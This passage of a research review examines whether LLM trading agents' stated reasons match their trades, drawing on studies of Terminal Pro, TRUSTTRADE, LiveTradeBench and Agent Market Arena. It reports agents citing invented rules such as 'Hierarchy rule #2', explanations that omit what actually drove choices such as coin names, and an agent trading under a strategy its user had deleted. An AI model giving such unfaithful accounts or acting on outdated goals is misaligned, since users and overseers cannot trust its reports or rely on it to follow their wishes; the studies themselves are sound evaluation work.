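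The position of a sentence in the prompt can also change the reasons agents give. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on Terminal Pro, describes tests from before the launch in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning. Agents mentioned fees in 3 percent of their reasoning when the sentence about the 2.3 percent fee was in the prompt's eighth paragraph, and in 74 percent after developers moved the same sentence to the first. The fee hadn't changed, so how often agents cite a factor is a poor measure of how much it matters.

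Agents also cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57 percent of sell decisions. The developers removed law-like wording from the prompt and told the model that its past decisions were not precedents, and the share fell to 3 percent. The September paper reports that fabrication continued in live trading, in 13.3 percent of trades at first and 6.1 percent three weeks later.

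In the most direct test of faithfulness in this work, Barton and colleagues took saved market situations and swapped the coins' names while keeping the market data the same, across 18,560 calls to models. The models chose coins named after animals more often than others, even when they cited market data in their explanations. Because the data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the names influenced the models' choices and that the explanations left it out.

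### Lost gains and broken plans

Of the 6,400 DXAP positions, 43.2 percent were up by at least 3 percent at some point within 24 hours, and 49.3 percent of those closed at a loss. These figures alone don't show that the agents failed to carry out a plan to take profits.

The figure may overstate what the agents gave up, because Barton and colleagues don't make clear whether the 24-hour window ended when an agent closed its position. In their August sample, the median position lasted about two hours. At a typical volatility of 0.8 percent an hour, a randomly moving price has a median peak gain of about 2.6 percent over 24 hours but 0.8 percent over two. The reported median was 2.5 percent, so many of the gains may have come after the agent had sold. Even when an agent still held a position as its gain disappeared, it couldn't have identified the peak at the time.

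Barton and colleagues estimate that closing every position automatically after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved results by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60 percent of the improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules they tested would have made the fleet profitable.

Agents stated limits like these in about 83 percent of entries. No agent abandoned its plan in the 131 exits where the software held the limits as standing orders, but this is weak evidence that agents keep to their plans, because the software carries out such orders by itself. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders, and an observer comparing stated limits with later trades could have wrongly blamed the model for all 24.

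In another case, an agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Like the agents in the file task that followed outdated notes, it acted consistently on its stated reason but was no longer doing what its user wanted.

### Different choices in the same situation

To compare models under identical conditions, Barton and colleagues saved 416 situations from seven days of trading and had three models respond to each. They scored every choice by regret, or how far it fell short of the best result available in hindsight. Average regret was between 2.63 and 2.64 percent for all three, so the test found no difference in the quality of their decisions.

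The models differed much more in how often they repeated a choice. In 280 cases, the researchers removed the option of staying out of the market and asked each model three times per case. Claude Fable 5 changed its coin or the direction of its bet in 35 percent of cases, while two Qwen 3.7 models did so in roughly 90 to 95 percent. Claude's rate matches that of a model that picks its favourite trade 87 percent of the time, because such a model would pick it three times in a row about 65 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the Qwen models must have picked their favourites less than half the time.

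Barton and colleagues describe this as a difference between model families, but their evidence comes from one Claude model and two closely related Qwen models. Forcing a trade may also have made choices less stable, because a model that would otherwise have waited has little basis for choosing one coin over another. The changes in choice didn't measurably affect results, since all the models' selections did about as well as chance. Still, 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July ran on one of these Qwen models, so much of the variation in their trading may have come from randomness in the model. If a model gives a confident reason for a different coin each time, those reasons can't explain its choice. Barton and colleagues report only the choices, so it isn't known how the reasons changed.

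Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, also found that agents often made different decisions under identical market conditions. Most of their tests simulated trading in Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024, a period the models' training data may have covered. The researchers also recorded provisional decisions as agents worked through price data, company accounts, news and sentiment. The models' provisional decisions often differed from their final ones, whereas 19 Harvard students and faculty members usually kept to their early decisions.

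Reversing a decision can be sensible if the later information is important. More consistent decisions also weren't necessarily safer. When Li and colleagues kept only information on which several models agreed, decisions became more consistent and average returns rose from about 10 to 26 percent, but the maximum drawdown grew from about 3 to 8 percent.

### Do the trades follow the market?

In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models managed simulated portfolios for 50 trading days, using live prices from the US stock market and from Polymarket, where people bet on events. The stock prompt asked for good returns over the next one to three months. Each day, each model wrote a short reason and chose how to divide its money among the assets. Another model then labelled whether the reason mentioned current holdings, past prices or news. News was the most common in both markets. The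 labels don't show what time horizon a reason referred to, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the labels predicted the day's trades.

They did test whether the trades depended on current conditions, by recalculating each model's returns as if it had held its portfolio from k days earlier. If an agent trades at random, old portfolios should do as well as new ones. On Polymarket, delays reduced returns by about 2 percent. In the stock market, a two-day delay raised them by 0.03 percent. Longer delays lowered stock returns, but the printed formula also drops days as the delay grows, leaving 18 of the 50 days at a delay of 16. Every model made money on stocks, so counting fewer days would lower the total even if timing made no difference.

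In two examples that Yu and colleagues chose to describe, agents bet for similar reasons but got different results. On October 13, 2025, most agents bet on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine after hopeful news, and the price hardly moved. Four days later, they increased that bet after news of a White House visit and made a profit.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which ran four agent designs with five models for two months in 2025. The agents traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. For Bitcoin, the researchers labelled each day's news as positive, neutral or negative and compared the labels with the agents' decisions to buy, sell or hold. In late August, one agent sold on signs of short-term exhaustion, although the news favoured Bitcoin in the long run. The sale doesn't contradict a long-term goal, because the agent was instructed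 to trade daily and the benchmark scored each decision on that day's price change.

A coder could misread "hold". In the agents' instructions, it meant having no position, so an agent that wanted to keep its Bitcoin for the long term had to answer "buy" every day.

The design of the agent affected results more than the model did. GPT-4.1 gained 40.8 percent on Tesla in one design and lost 38.7 percent in another. A third design produced the same results with all five models, to two decimal places. Qian and colleagues attribute this to its structure, in which many specialised agents report to managers. Another possible explanation is that the models' output, including their reasons, had no effect on the trades.

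### Getting more from trading records

Records from live markets include pressures that small simulations leave out, such as real fees, users who change their minds and software that fails. With thousands of positions, researchers can find patterns too faint to notice in one agent, such as the influence of the displayed list. But a large number of positions can overstate the evidence. For example, 1,544 of the 3,454 active Terminal Pro vaults bought the same coin within an hour on March 1. They ran the same model on the same market data, and each purchase made the coin look more popular to the other vaults, so their reasons were far from independent. Barton and colleagues found that intervals calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, and now treat the market day as the unit of analysis.

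Live markets also have no reference action like the one in the bandit and poker studies, and calculating regret requires hindsight that the agents didn't have. These records usually don't isolate causes either, because users choose their own settings and agents choose their own trades.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, ranks an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence about why it traded. Studies record these explanations more often than any other kind of evidence, but rarely check whether the agent would make the same decision again from identical inputs. No study in the survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

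Researchers could still use the existing Terminal Pro logs to test directly whether agents hold coins longer when they give long-term reasons for buying them. The logs link each vault's settings, prompt, reasoning and trades. Coders who can't see the later trades could label each purchase as short-term or long-term from its stated reason. Researchers could then compare how long agents held the coins in each group, among vaults with the same holding-style setting. If agents sold the long-term group just as quickly, users couldn't rely on the stated reason to predict how long their agent would hold a coin.
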